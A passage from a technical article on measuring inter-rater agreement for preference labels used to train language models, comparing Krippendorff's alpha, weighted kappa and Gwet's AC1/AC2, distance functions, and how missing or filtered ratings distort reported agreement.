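where c_min and c_max are the ends of the scale. It sounds suitable for signed preferences, but it makes steps near the ends more expensive than steps near the middle. On a scale from −2 to +2, the distance from "slightly better" to "much better" is 1/7 and the distance from a tie to "slightly better" is 1/15. A team that considers the direction of a preference more important than its strength would want the opposite. His ratio distance, ((c − k)/(c + k))², is unusable on a signed scale because the denominator is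 zero for −1 against +1.

### Why the same ratings give different alphas

The reference points of 1 and 0 are the same for every distance function. Values between them depend on whether raters who disagree tend to choose labels that are close together.

To see this, it helps to split D_o/D_e into two factors. The first is how often ratings of the same comparison mismatch, relative to random pairs. In the running data set this is 0.727/0.836, or 0.87, whatever the distance. The second is how large the mismatches are, relative to the mismatches among random pairs:

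alpha = 1 − 0.87 × (average size of observed mismatches / average size of chance mismatches).

| Distance | Average observed mismatch | Average chance mismatch | Ratio | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Absolute difference | 1.50 | 2.04 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Three direction tiers | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Bipolar | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Rank-based | 14.81 | 24.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
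| Squared difference | 2.50 | 5.17 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

None of the observed mismatches is more than two steps wide, but 35% of random mismatches are three or four steps wide. Squaring the difference gives these wide mismatches a lot of weight, so expected disagreement rises much more than observed disagreement, and alpha goes up.

The rank-based distance makes both observed and expected disagreement larger than the nominal distance does. Haldar and Hockenmaier overlook the increase in expected disagreement, the denominator in alpha, when they suggest that the rank-based distance often produces a lower alpha because it increases observed disagreement. In Krippendorff's 12-item example, alpha is higher with the rank-based distance (0.815) than with the nominal one (0.743). Absolute differences give 0.80 and squared differences 0.849, so the four distances fall in the same order as in the running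 data set.

Alpha can also fall, as it does if the same 11 ratings are arranged as P1 (+2, −2), P2 (+2, −1), P3 (+1, +1, −2), P4 (0, −1) and P5 (+1, +1). The number of matches is unchanged, so nominal alpha is still 0.13. But the mismatches are now larger than chance would produce, so alpha drops to −0.17 with absolute differences, −0.47 with squared differences and −0.48 with the rank-based distance. If squared-difference alpha is much higher than nominal alpha, most disagreements are between nearby labels. If it is much lower, some raters may be reading the scale backwards or judging by different criteria.

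In a small sample, the choice of distance function can clearly change the measured agreement. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) used a four-point scale to rate how ready various AI governance mechanisms were for use, and a second rater independently rated seven of them. The two raters matched on five and were one point apart on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which can also use distances, was 0.53 with nominal distances, 0.63 with absolute differences and 0.74 with squared differences. On a common verbal scale, 0.53 is "moderate" agreement and 0.74 is "substantial".

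Observed disagreement was the same in all three calculations because a one-point disagreement has a distance of 1 under each function. The entire increase came from the chance baseline, which rose from 0.61 to 0.78 to 1.10. Ansari committed to squared differences before comparing any ratings, and reported all three values and the raw matches. This is good practice because an analyst who tries several distances and reports only the highest value can make ordinary data look reliable. Seven items are too few for a precise estimate with any distance. One more match would have raised the squared-difference value from 0.74 to 0.87.

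### Do absolute differences bias alpha?

Absolute differences respect the order of the labels and are less sensitive than squared differences to a few extreme ratings. However, Hughes calls their use in alpha "disastrous" because the resulting estimate is much too low and leads to wrong conclusions about agreement.

His example uses 323 pairs of magnetic resonance measurements of hip cartilage. Each pair has one measurement taken with a contrast agent and one without, and the question was whether the two kinds agree well enough to be interchangeable. Alpha was 0.84 with squared differences (95% interval 0.81 to 0.86) and 0.61 with absolute differences (0.58 to 0.65). The first result suggests that doctors might be able to do without the contrast agent, which carries some risk for patients. The second gives much weaker support for this. The intervals are far apart, so sampling error doesn't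 explain the difference.

The random-effects model from the previous section, with item variance σ_τ² and error variance σ_ε², does explain most of it. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Two ratings of the same item differ only in their errors, so the difference between them has variance 2σ_ε². Ratings of different items also differ in their item effects, which gives a variance of 2(σ_τ² + σ_ε²).
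2. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation s is s√(2/π). With absolute distances, D_o is therefore proportional to √(σ_ε²), and with many items D_e is proportional to √(σ_τ² + σ_ε²).
3. The constants cancel, so D_o/D_e = √(σ_ε² / (σ_τ² + σ_ε²)). The fraction under the root is 1 minus the intraclass correlation, which is what squared-difference alpha estimates.

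The result is

alpha with absolute differences = 1 − √(1 − alpha with squared differences).

A squared-difference alpha of 0.75 becomes 0.50. For the cartilage data, the formula turns 0.837 into 0.60, close to the 0.61 that Hughes found.

This supports his warning in one sense. Absolute differences underestimate the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between items, and collecting more data won't fix this. But they are biased only as an estimate of that quantity. They correctly estimate a different one, which is how much smaller the typical gap between two ratings becomes when they concern the same item. A value of 0.50 means that two ratings of the same comparison are typically half as far apart as two ratings drawn at random. This is also a meaningful measure of agreement, and arguably easier to explain than a share of variance.

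A team that switched to absolute differences but kept the usual cut-offs would unintentionally set a much stricter standard. Under the normal model, an absolute-difference alpha of 0.800 requires an intraclass correlation of 0.96, and an alpha of 0.667 requires 0.89.

The formula is also unreliable for labels with few categories. It happens to work well on the running data set, where it predicts 0.35 and the actual value is 0.36. In Krippendorff's 12-item example, it predicts 0.61, but the actual value is 0.80. Raters in that example agreed perfectly on eight of the 11 items with at least two ratings, and a normal model doesn't produce so many exact matches along with a few large errors. It is safer to calculate the absolute version from the data than to convert a published value.

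### What software means by "ordinal"

In most programs for computing alpha, the user chooses a level of measurement. "Ordinal" is the natural choice for preference labels, but not all programs use the same distance function for it.

In his R package krippendorffsalpha, Hughes uses the squared difference for "ordinal", assuming that adjacent ranks are equally far apart, so the "ordinal" and "interval" settings give identical results. In the manual for version 1.1-2, *Measuring Agreement Using Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* (2022), he notes that the squared difference may be inappropriate for ordinal data and advises users to supply their own function in that case. Selecting "ordinal" for the running data set would give an alpha of 0.58, whereas Krippendorff's ordinal distance gives 0.48.

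Freelon's calculator ReCal OIR implements Krippendorff's own ordinal variant. The R package DescTools also offers an "ordinal" setting, in a function taken from the older package irr. Lemon's help page for the function, *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Coefficient*, doesn't give the formula, but it uses Krippendorff's 12-item data as its worked example. Any program's "ordinal" setting can be tested on those data: a result of 0.815 means it uses the rank-based distance, and 0.849 means it uses the squared difference.

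Custom distances can cause smaller discrepancies. A Perl module on MetaCPAN accepts user-written distance functions and includes some for labels that are sets, which would suit a task where raters can tick several reasons for a preference. According to the module's documentation, results for one of the included functions, MASI, may differ slightly from those of the Python library NLTK, which rounds the weights to two decimal places. A published alpha is therefore easiest to reproduce when it comes with the distance formula or the full matrix, and the software's name and version.

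## Weighted kappa, Gwet's AC2 and the correction for chance

Like alpha, weighted kappa and Gwet's AC2 can take the distance between labels into account, and language model developers report both. All three coefficients use the general formula for chance correction given earlier. When two raters label every item, the three have the same observed agreement, so any differences between them come from how they estimate expected agreement.

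### Weighted kappa

Cohen's original kappa, from 1960, applies to two raters who label the same items. Its expected agreement is the probability that they would match if each assigned labels independently at random in their observed proportions. This probability is the sum over k of p_Ak p_Bk, where p_Ak and p_Bk are the shares of rater A's and rater B's labels in category k.

Weighted kappa, from 1968, gives partial credit for near agreement. Each pair of labels has a weight, which is 1 minus the ratio of the distance between them to the largest distance on the scale. Quadratic weights use the squared difference as the distance, so on the five-point preference scale, labels zero to four steps apart have weights of 1, 0.94, 0.75, 0.44 and 0. Observed agreement is the average weight of the pairs in the data, and expected agreement is the average weight when every one of A's labels is paired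 with every one of B's.

Suppose rater A labels four comparisons −2, −1, 0 and +1, and rater B labels the same four −1, 0, +1 and +2. Every pair is one step apart, so observed agreement is 15/16, or 0.94. The 16 possible pairings of A's labels with B's have an average squared difference of 3.5, so expected agreement is 1 − 3.5/16, or 0.78. Weighted kappa is (0.9375 − 0.7813)/(1 − 0.7813) = 0.71. The raters rank the comparisons identically, but kappa is below 1 because B's labels are always one step higher.

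No rearrangement of these labels would give a higher value. Rapallo (2020) points out in *Analysis of the Weighted Kappa and Its Maximum with Markov Moves* that kappa cannot reach 1 when the raters' label frequencies differ. He also summarises the theoretical case for the two usual sets of weights. Quadratic weights let weighted kappa be interpreted as an intraclass correlation. With linear weights, which use the absolute difference, it is a weighted average of the unweighted kappas from splitting the scale in two at each possible point. The preference scale can be split at four points, one of which separates labels that favour the first response from all the others.

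Kappa is also poorly suited to preference data because it requires a fixed rater A and a fixed rater B. In a large collection, different people usually label each comparison, so "rater A" is only the first column of a file. Four comparisons in the running data set have two ratings: P1 (+2, +1), P2 (+1, −1), P4 (0, +2) and P5 (+1, +1). Quadratic weighted kappa is −0.29 with the labels in this order. Swapping the two labels on P4 raises it to 0.10, even though their order is arbitrary. A coefficient that pools the labels gives the same value for either order.

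### Coefficients that pool the labels

Scott's pi (1955) is older than kappa. It estimates expected agreement from both raters' combined labels, as the sum of p_k², where p_k is the share of all ratings with label k. In 1971 Fleiss extended it to any number of raters by taking the share of matching pairs of ratings on each item and averaging it over the items. The usual name, Fleiss' kappa, is misleading because the coefficient generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa.

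For two annotators, nominal labels and no missing values, alpha is Scott's pi with the small-sample correction described earlier, and is not mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa, as James states. *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval and Ratio Data* shows the difference with a ten-item example. One rater marks a trait as present in seven people and the other in six, and they agree on seven of the ten. Kappa's expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, so kappa is 0.35. Pooling the labels gives 65% "present" and 35% "absent", which raises expected agreement to 0.545 and lowers pi to 0.34. The correction for 20 ratings then brings alpha to 0.37.

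With nominal labels, pi is never higher than kappa, because pooling adds the sum of (p_Ak − p_Bk)²/4 to expected agreement. Alpha can be higher or lower than kappa. It is higher in this example but was lower in the earlier literature review, where one researcher was much stricter than the other. When there are many items and the two raters have similar label frequencies, the three coefficients are almost the same.

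### When one label dominates

The choice of coefficient matters far more when most ratings have the same label. Suppose two raters each label 200 comparisons:

| | B: first better | B: second better |
|---|---|---|
| A: first better | 165 | 15 |
| A: second better | 15 | 5 |

Two raters agree on 170 of 200 comparisons (85%), and 90% of their labels are "first better". Expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so pi is (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.17. Kappa is also 0.17, because both raters choose "first better" equally often.

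Many researchers consider such a low value paradoxical when raw agreement is high. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives a more extreme example in which two raters decide whether 125 people have a trait. They agree on 118 (94.4%), but pi is −0.03. He calls this the opposite of what intuition suggests and proposes a different coefficient, AC1.

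AC1 rests on the idea that only some ratings are guesses, so only some of the agreement can be due to chance. For two labels, Gwet's estimate of expected agreement has two parts:

1. If at least one rater guesses by flipping a fair coin, the two match half the time.
2. If raters guessed on every item, each label would get about half of the ratings. A very uneven split is therefore a sign that they rarely guess. Gwet approximates the share of items that involve a guess by 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of ratings with one of the labels. This is 1 for an even split and approaches 0 as one label takes over.

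The product is 2p(1 − p). For the 200 comparisons it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.85 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.82. With q labels, the formula for expected agreement becomes

1/(q − 1) × the sum over k of p_k(1 − p_k).

As one label becomes more common, the agreement expected by chance rises towards 1 under pi and falls towards 0 under AC1. This is why the same table gives a pi of 0.17 and an AC1 of 0.82.

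### Is 0.17 or 0.82 the better answer?

Gwet's main argument is that a measure of the raters shouldn't depend so heavily on what they happen to rate. Suppose that two raters are each correct 95% of the time, whichever response is better, and that they make their errors independently. They will agree on 90.5% of comparisons regardless of how often the first response is the better one. Kappa and AC1 can be calculated for different sets of comparisons:

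| First response really is better | Kappa | AC1 | "Second better" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of comparisons | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 16% |

Kappa's fall from 0.81 to 0.14 reflects a real change in the data, as the last column shows. The fall seems to support Gwet because the raters are just as accurate, but when the second response is rarely better, most "second better" labels are mistakes. A reward model trained on those labels would learn mostly from errors, and this can't be seen from an AC1 of 0.89. The same reading applies to Gwet's 125-person example. The raters marked the trait as absent seven times between them and never for the same person, so the table is no evidence that they could recognise its absence.

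Critics can also object that AC1 gives high scores to raters who barely distinguish between items. The careless raters from the earlier example, who chose "first better" 90% of the time without reading, agreed on 82% of comparisons by chance. Their pi is 0, but their AC1 is (0.82 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.78. The raters in the table of 200 comparisons, who show some ability to find the cases where the second response is better, have an AC1 only 0.04 higher.

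The disagreement is about how raters label when they don't know the answer. Gwet assumes that they choose either label with equal probability, though he acknowledges that this may not always be true. His simulations make the same assumption. When 95% of people had the trait, pi and kappa underestimated the true reliability by 32% to 63%, and AC1 by about 2% at most. These results confirm that his approximation works if raters guess this way, but they don't test whether raters do. If raters instead fall back on the most common label, guessing can make a label dominant, and using AC1 will wrongly count that dominance as evidence of knowledge.

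The agreement table can't settle the question. Both of the following accounts reproduce the counts for the 200 comparisons exactly:

- The first response is better in 98% of comparisons. Each rater recognises the better response 84% of the time and otherwise flips a coin.
- The first response is better in 90% of comparisons. Each rater recognises the better response 41% of the time and otherwise guesses "first" nine times out of ten.

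The raters are far more capable in the first account than in the second. To find out which is closer to the truth, a developer could show the same comparisons to similar raters with the order of the responses reversed. These raters would choose "second" 90% of the time under the coin-flip account, but only 43% of the time if they have a habit of choosing whichever response comes first.

Developers who randomise the order of responses usually get about equal numbers of "first" and "second" labels. The dominant-label problem is more common when most comparisons are ties, unsafe responses are rare, or raters give nearly every response a high quality score.

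### One model of guessing behind all the coefficients

Although pi and AC1 can give such different values, they and the other coefficients in this section follow from the same assumptions about raters. A rater knows the right label on some items and guesses on the rest, choosing each label in proportion to how common it is thought to be. These proportions can't be observed directly. For nominal labels and complete data, the coefficients differ only in how these proportions are estimated.

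Let g_k be the estimated probability that a guess is label k. The probability that the guess matches another rater's label is the sum of p_k g_k, which every coefficient uses as its expected agreement. The last two columns give the resulting coefficients for the ten-item example and the 200 comparisons.

| Coefficient | g_k | Ten items | 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1/q | 0.40 | 0.70 |
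| Cohen's kappa | the other rater's share of label k | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Scott's pi | p_k | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | (n_k − 1)/(n − 1) | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| AC1 | (1 − p_k)/(q − 1) | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Here n_k is the number of ratings with label k. Alpha's g_k comes from the earlier slips-of-paper calculation. Fleiss' kappa uses the same g_k as pi.

The entry for AC1 is odd because, for the 200 comparisons, it gives "first better" a probability of only 0.1, although raters chose that label 90% of the time. In this model, AC1 therefore implies that guessing raters avoid the most common label. Gwet derived the formula differently, but this implication makes it harder to defend as a general description of guessing. S, which spreads guesses evenly over the labels, is easier to justify if raters really do guess as if flipping a coin.

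Another option is to start from equal proportions and rely more on the observed frequencies as the number of items grows. This coefficient equals S when there are no data and approaches pi and alpha in large samples. In its proposer's simulations, it did as well as the older coefficients when the labels were equally common and better when they were very unequal. For a large preference dataset it would be almost identical to alpha, so it mainly helps with small samples.

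All of this assumes that each item has a right label. That is reasonable for a medical diagnosis or a factual error, but less so for the earlier question about a gold or a silver necklace, where two raters may both know exactly what they prefer and still disagree. Guessing then describes the disagreement poorly, so expected agreement is better understood as a reference point than as an estimate of how often people guessed.

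### Gwet's AC2

AC2 extends AC1 to ordered labels. Its observed agreement is the average weight of the pairs of ratings on each item, averaged over items. Its expected agreement is

T/(q(q − 1)) × the sum over k of p_k(1 − p_k),

where T is the sum of all the weights in the q × q table, including the 1s on the diagonal. If only identical labels have a weight above 0, T equals q and the formula reduces to the one for AC1.

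For the running data set with quadratic weights, the calculation is:

1. The average weights within P1 to P5 are 15/16, 3/4, 23/24, 3/4 and 1. Their mean, 0.879, is the observed agreement.
2. The 25 weights sum to 18.75, and 18.75/(5 × 4) = 0.9375.
3. Gwet calculates the label shares so that every comparison counts equally, however many ratings it has. From −2 to +2 they are 0.133, 0.167, 0.100, 0.400 and 0.200, and the sum of p_k(1 − p_k) is 0.744.
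4. Expected agreement is 0.9375 × 0.744 = 0.698.
5. AC2 is (0.879 − 0.698)/(1 − 0.698) = 0.60.

Including P6's single label in the shares lowers AC2 slightly, to 0.595. Alpha with squared differences was 0.58. The coefficients are close because the raters used the whole scale and no label dominates.

Alpha and AC2 diverge when ratings cluster at one end of the scale. Suppose raters ignore the responses and flip a coin between "slightly better" (+1) and "much better" (+2). Their ratings match half the time and are one step apart otherwise, so observed agreement with quadratic weights is 0.97. Pairing ratings at random would give the same figure, so alpha is about 0. AC2's expected agreement is only 0.47, so its coefficient is 0.94.

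AC2 is this high because its expected agreement depends on how evenly raters used the labels but not on how far apart those labels are. The expected agreement would also be 0.47 if the raters were switching between −2 and +2. AC1 doesn't have this weakness, since it ignores distance altogether. The weakness is a good reason to be cautious about AC2 with quadratic weights when nearly all ratings are in two neighbouring categories.

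### What language model developers have used

Meta chose AC2 for the human evaluation of Llama 2-Chat, its 2023 family of chat models, because its researchers found it the most stable measure across their tests. Three people judged each comparison between models on more than 4,000 prompts. On a seven-point helpfulness scale, AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lower when the models had similar win rates than when one was clearly better.

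For safety ratings on a five-point scale, AC2 ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, with an average of 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat. It was higher for batches with few safety violations. Raters may well have agreed more on those batches, since obviously harmless responses are easy to judge. But few violations also mean that most ratings are in the upper categories, which lowers AC2's expected agreement and raises the coefficient even if the raters are no more consistent. The same could be true of the helpfulness ratings where there was a clear winner. AC2 alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from better agreement.

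Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues at Bloomberg (2025) directly compared coefficients in *LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had six language models rate search results for legal questions on a four-point scale, then compared those ratings with people's. They recommend AC2 when ratings are skewed and alpha when ratings are balanced.

| Judge | Raw agreement | Alpha | AC2, linear | AC2, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
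| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

These results are weak evidence for the recommendation. Alpha and both versions of AC2 rank GPT-4o first, Mistral second and the smaller Prometheus model last. AC2 with linear weights is lower than alpha for five of the six judges, so AC2 doesn't consistently correct an underestimate. For GPT-4o, changing AC2's weights from linear to quadratic has a larger effect than replacing alpha with either version of AC2. Pradhan and colleagues don't state which distance they used for alpha, so the difference between alpha and AC2 can't be attributed to the correction for chance alone. They also had no independent measure of the judges'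 reliability, which they would need to show that AC2 is more accurate.

They also explain AC2 incorrectly, describing 1 − Σp_k² as the denominator that keeps it stable. That expression is alpha's expected disagreement for nominal labels, apart from the small-sample correction, and it shrinks towards 0 as one label's share of the ratings approaches 1. AC2's expected *agreement* is proportional to this quantity, so it too shrinks towards 0, and AC2's denominator approaches 1.

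Developers have continued to choose Gwet's coefficients for ratings that cluster in part of the scale. *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, uses AC2 with quadratic weights because its quality ratings are concentrated near the top of a five-point scale. AC2's expected agreement falls as ratings become more concentrated, whereas that of kappa and alpha rises. The paper instead attributes AC2's stability to estimating chance from the observed distribution of ratings, which kappa and alpha also do. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) also uses a weighted AC2, for five-point ratings of conversations, and reports values of 0.52 to 0.87 between human raters.

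*LUNAR* (2026), a benchmark for personalised language models, shows the effect of this choice. Two people rated how human-like a sample of queries was, with average scores of 4.79 and 4.73 out of 5. They gave the same score 72.9% of the time and never differed by more than one point, and AC1 was 0.67. If all their scores were 4s and 5s, about 76% were 5s, and two people who scored at random in those proportions would match 64% of the time. Pi would then be only about 0.26. The raters clearly agreed that the queries were human-like, but the scores provide much less evidence that they could tell the more human-like queries from the rest.

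AC1 also depends on q, the number of labels the software counts. With the same assumed scores, AC1 is 0.70 if q is 5 (the full scale) and 0.57 if q is 2 (only the labels that raters used). Adding options that nobody chooses therefore makes agreement look better under AC1 but doesn't change pi or alpha. *ChemExplain* avoids this ambiguity by stating that it calculates AC2 over all five categories. A reader who also has the counts for each label can calculate alpha's expected disagreement and check how much of a high AC2 comes from clustering.

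## Missing ratings and sparse assignment of raters

Two coefficients can give different values for the same preference data because they model chance differently. They can also differ because, when some comparisons have more ratings than others, the formula determines how much each comparison counts. The analyst then has to assume that the missing ratings would resemble the observed ones, which is often false in preference data.

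### What counts as a missing rating

A rating can be missing for several reasons. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) distinguishes ratings that the researchers planned but lost from ratings that the design never requested. Raters can also see a comparison and decline to choose, which looks the same as a missing rating in a file that records only preferences.

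An analyst can safely treat a rating that nobody requested as missing if the assignment of raters was unrelated to how much they were likely to agree. If a rating was requested but lost, the cause matters. A server fault that deletes one day's work is probably harmless, but a time limit that cuts raters off while they read long responses removes the harder comparisons.

"Cannot judge" is an answer, so it should not count as missing. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2026) uses a similar rule to measure agreement between people who mark objects in images. If a rater was assigned an image and left an object unmarked, the paper treats this as a decision that there is no object, which disagrees with anyone who marked it. Values count as missing only for tasks the rater never received. The rule doesn't fully apply to preferences, because a skipped comparison doesn't reveal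 which response the rater would have chosen. But the skip does show that the rater found the choice difficult or impossible, and deleting it loses that information.

Coding "cannot judge" as 0 on the signed preference scale is also a mistake, because 0 means the responses are about equally good. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) recommends keeping blanks, explicit negative answers and abstentions separate. In GoEmotions, one of the datasets it examines, raters could mark a text as very unclear instead of choosing an emotion. They did so in 3,411 of 211,225 cases (1.6%), but the rate for individual raters ranged from 0 to about 12.6%. A preference dataset with a similar option could report both agreement on whether a comparison can be judged and agreement on the preference among raters who judged it.

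### How developers assign raters

The design that needs the fewest ratings collects one rating for most comparisons and two or more for a small overlap set. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025) describes such a pilot study for 600 videos of children playing. Six assistants each rate 20 of 60 videos, so each of the 60 gets two ratings. The results show whether one rater per video is enough for the other 540. This works only if the overlap set resembles the rest. If the team picks clear examples for the pilot, it will overestimate agreement in the full collection.

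A second design assigns each comparison to two or more raters from a large pool. Most pairs of raters then share few comparisons or none, which some researchers see as an obstacle to measuring agreement. *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024) reports no group agreement for two exercises because the graders had scored different subsets of the answers. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses Cohen's kappa rather than Krippendorff's alpha or Fleiss' kappa because its roughly 1,000 raters rarely had samples in common. That lack of overlap is instead a reason to use alpha, since Cohen's kappa assumes that the same two raters rate every item.

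Developers can also assign extra raters to items on which the first raters disagree. HelpSteer2 started with three raters per response and added two more if their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points on a five-point scale. Responses had 3.41 raters on average, so about a fifth of them needed the extra two if every response had either three or five.

### How much each comparison counts

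As the earlier calculations showed, alpha drops comparisons with a single rating and weights the others by their number of ratings, whereas Fleiss' kappa and AC2 weight every item equally in observed agreement. In *TripleGrader*, a tool for grading extracted facts, Lamichhane and Yue (2026) use a multi-rater kappa that also averages over items, and they point out that alpha differs from it in this respect.

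Moons and Vandervieren's formula for a varying number of raters uses a third scheme, which adds up all the pairs of ratings before dividing. An item with five ratings has ten pairs, so it counts ten times as much as an item with two ratings, which has one pair.

These choices matter if difficult comparisons have more ratings. Suppose a developer knows that medical prompts are hard to judge and assigns five raters to each of 20 medical comparisons, but only two to each of 80 easier ones. Raters make a forced choice and use both labels equally often, so expected disagreement is about 50%. Pairs of raters disagree 20% of the time on the easier comparisons and 50% on the medical ones.

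| Weighting | Share of the weight on hard comparisons | Observed disagreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every comparison equally | 20% | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| By number of ratings | 38% | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| By number of pairs | 71% | 0.41 | 0.17 |

If every comparison had two ratings, all three schemes would give 0.48. Alpha falls to 0.37 only because the developer paid for more ratings of the hard comparisons.

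The appropriate weighting depends on how the developer will use the labels. If the reward model is trained on one majority label per comparison, each comparison has the same influence on training, so equal weights describe the data better. If every rating becomes a separate training example, weighting by ratings is a closer match. Weighting by pairs is harder to justify, because no common training method gives a comparison with five ratings ten times the influence of one with two.

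The problem is worse when the first ratings determine which comparisons get more ratings. Suppose two raters label 200 forced-choice comparisons and agree on 140 of them (70%), and a third rater then labels the 60 they disagreed on. Whatever the third rater chooses, each of those 60 comparisons ends with a two-to-one split, in which one of the three pairs of raters agrees and two don't.

| Ratings used | Observed disagreement | Coefficient |
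|---|---|---|
| First two only | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| All, every comparison equally | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All, by number of ratings | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| All, by number of pairs | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Third ratings collected to break ties change the coefficient but provide no evidence about agreement, because the observed disagreement would be the same if the third person had flipped a coin. Developers who use tie-breakers should therefore compute agreement from the ratings they planned for every comparison and use the extra ones only to settle the label.

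### When missing ratings are not a random sample

Coefficients that skip empty cells generally rely on the ratings being missing completely at random, meaning that the chance of a rating being absent doesn't depend on the comparison, the rater or the label the rater would have given. Moons and Vandervieren acknowledge that their formulas assume this when ratings are lost, because they treat the available data as representative of the full data. Assigning raters at random makes the assumption reasonable for ratings that nobody requested, but not for ratings that raters chose to skip or developers later deleted.

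Skipping close comparisons can raise alpha substantially even when raters' judgments stay the same. Suppose two raters see 1,000 forced-choice comparisons and disagree on 10% of the 700 clear ones and 50% of the 300 close ones. Overall disagreement is 22%, and with balanced labels alpha is 0.56. If each rater instead independently skips half of the close comparisons, only 75 of them have ratings from both. Disagreement falls to 14% and alpha rises to 0.72.

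A developer who has recorded the skips can check for this problem by computing alpha on the labels "answered" and "skipped". If the skips were random, this alpha would be close to 0. In the example it is 0.41, which shows that the raters tend to skip the same comparisons. A value near 0 doesn't prove that the skips are harmless, because the check misses cases where each rater avoids different comparisons for personal reasons.

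#### HelpSteer2's exclusions

HelpSteer2 deliberately removed disagreement. Of up to five ratings per response, it kept only the three that agreed most. The data vendor also removed annotations from raters who consistently disagreed with others. HelpSteer2 then dropped pairs of responses if the remaining helpfulness scores for either response differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. In total, the final dataset excludes about half of all annotations.

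Keeping the three of five ratings that agree best produces agreement almost automatically. With two labels, any five ratings include at least three identical ones, so five people flipping coins would appear unanimous after selection. On a five-point scale, any five scores include three within 2 points of each other, and five scores chosen at random include three within 1 point 89% of the time. High agreement after this step is therefore weak evidence that the raters understood the task the same way.

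Wang and colleagues used the filters to reduce noise in the training data. They recognised that some differences reflect personal preference and chose the 2-point limit as a compromise. The exclusions may well have made the data better for training. But the last filter raised the published kappa for helpfulness from 0.706 to 0.791 without any change in how people rated, and the higher figure describes only the responses that remained.

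The public release is filtered, so it doesn't show how much raters originally disagreed, and it would mislead a researcher studying why people disagree. Zhang and colleagues instead used all the annotations, which covered about 12,000 pairs of responses, compared with 10,681 in the release. Raters had diverging preferences on 24% of the pairs in the full set.

#### A sparse rater in an emotion study

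Selection is harder to diagnose when a rater chooses what to label. Three research assistants in the study by Öhman and colleagues labelled the emotions in 1,677 short passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Rater A1 assigned an emotion to 1,593 passages and A3 to 1,369, but A2 did so for only 184.

The study measures overlap with an F1 score. For each emotion, this is twice the number of passages where both raters chose it, divided by the number of times each rater chose it, added together. The study then averages the scores over eight emotions.

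| Pair | All passages | The 184 that A2 labelled |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| A2 and A3 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| A1 and A3 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The first two rows suggest that A2's blanks caused most of the apparent disagreement. But the score for A1 and A3 also rises on these 184 passages, which A2's blanks can't explain, so A2 must have labelled passages on which the other two were already more likely to agree. Öhman and colleagues conclude that they can't separate sparse participation from the selection of items, so they decline to present the filtered scores as corrected. If the project had randomly assigned A2 those 184 passages, restricting the comparison to them would have fairly removed the effect of the blanks.

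Leaving A2 out altogether isn't clearly better. In earlier experiments on the same data, classifiers trained without A2's labels had slightly lower F1 scores under every training objective.

#### Testing how much the exclusions matter

Analysts who still have the excluded items can compute the coefficient with those items handled in several ways. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao, 2020) does this for an Italian government experiment that compared peer review with an algorithm based on citations and journal rankings. The algorithm gave no score when the two indicators conflicted. The agency left out these inconclusive articles before computing weighted kappa, which reduced the sample from 9,199 to 7,597.

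Baccini and colleagues obtained a kappa of 0.34 when they also dropped the inconclusive articles. Kappa was 0.36 when they kept the available peer-review scores for estimating chance agreement, and 0.23 when they kept inconclusive articles in the calculation but gave them no credit for agreement. The last treatment is arguably too harsh, because a missing score isn't a disagreement with the reviewers. But it is useful for judging how well the algorithm could replace peer review for all the articles it would have to assess. Developers of a preference dataset could report kappa under the same three treatments for comparisons that raters skipped or developers removed.

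### Two estimators for incomplete data

van Oest and Girard (2021), in *Weighting Schemes and Incomplete Data*, extend the coefficient described earlier that starts from equal label proportions and gradually relies more on the observed ones. Their version accepts missing ratings and any weights for near agreement, so it can be used on signed preference labels.

The main advantage of a Bayesian estimate is that it gives a more stable measure of how common each label is. A simple version with a uniform prior works as if each label had one extra, imaginary rating. In the running data set, the label 0 accounts for 1 of the 11 pairable ratings, or 9%. Adding one imaginary rating for each of the five labels raises its share to 2/16, or 13%, and lowers the share of +1 from 36% to 31%. The prior has more influence in sparse data because there are fewer real ratings.

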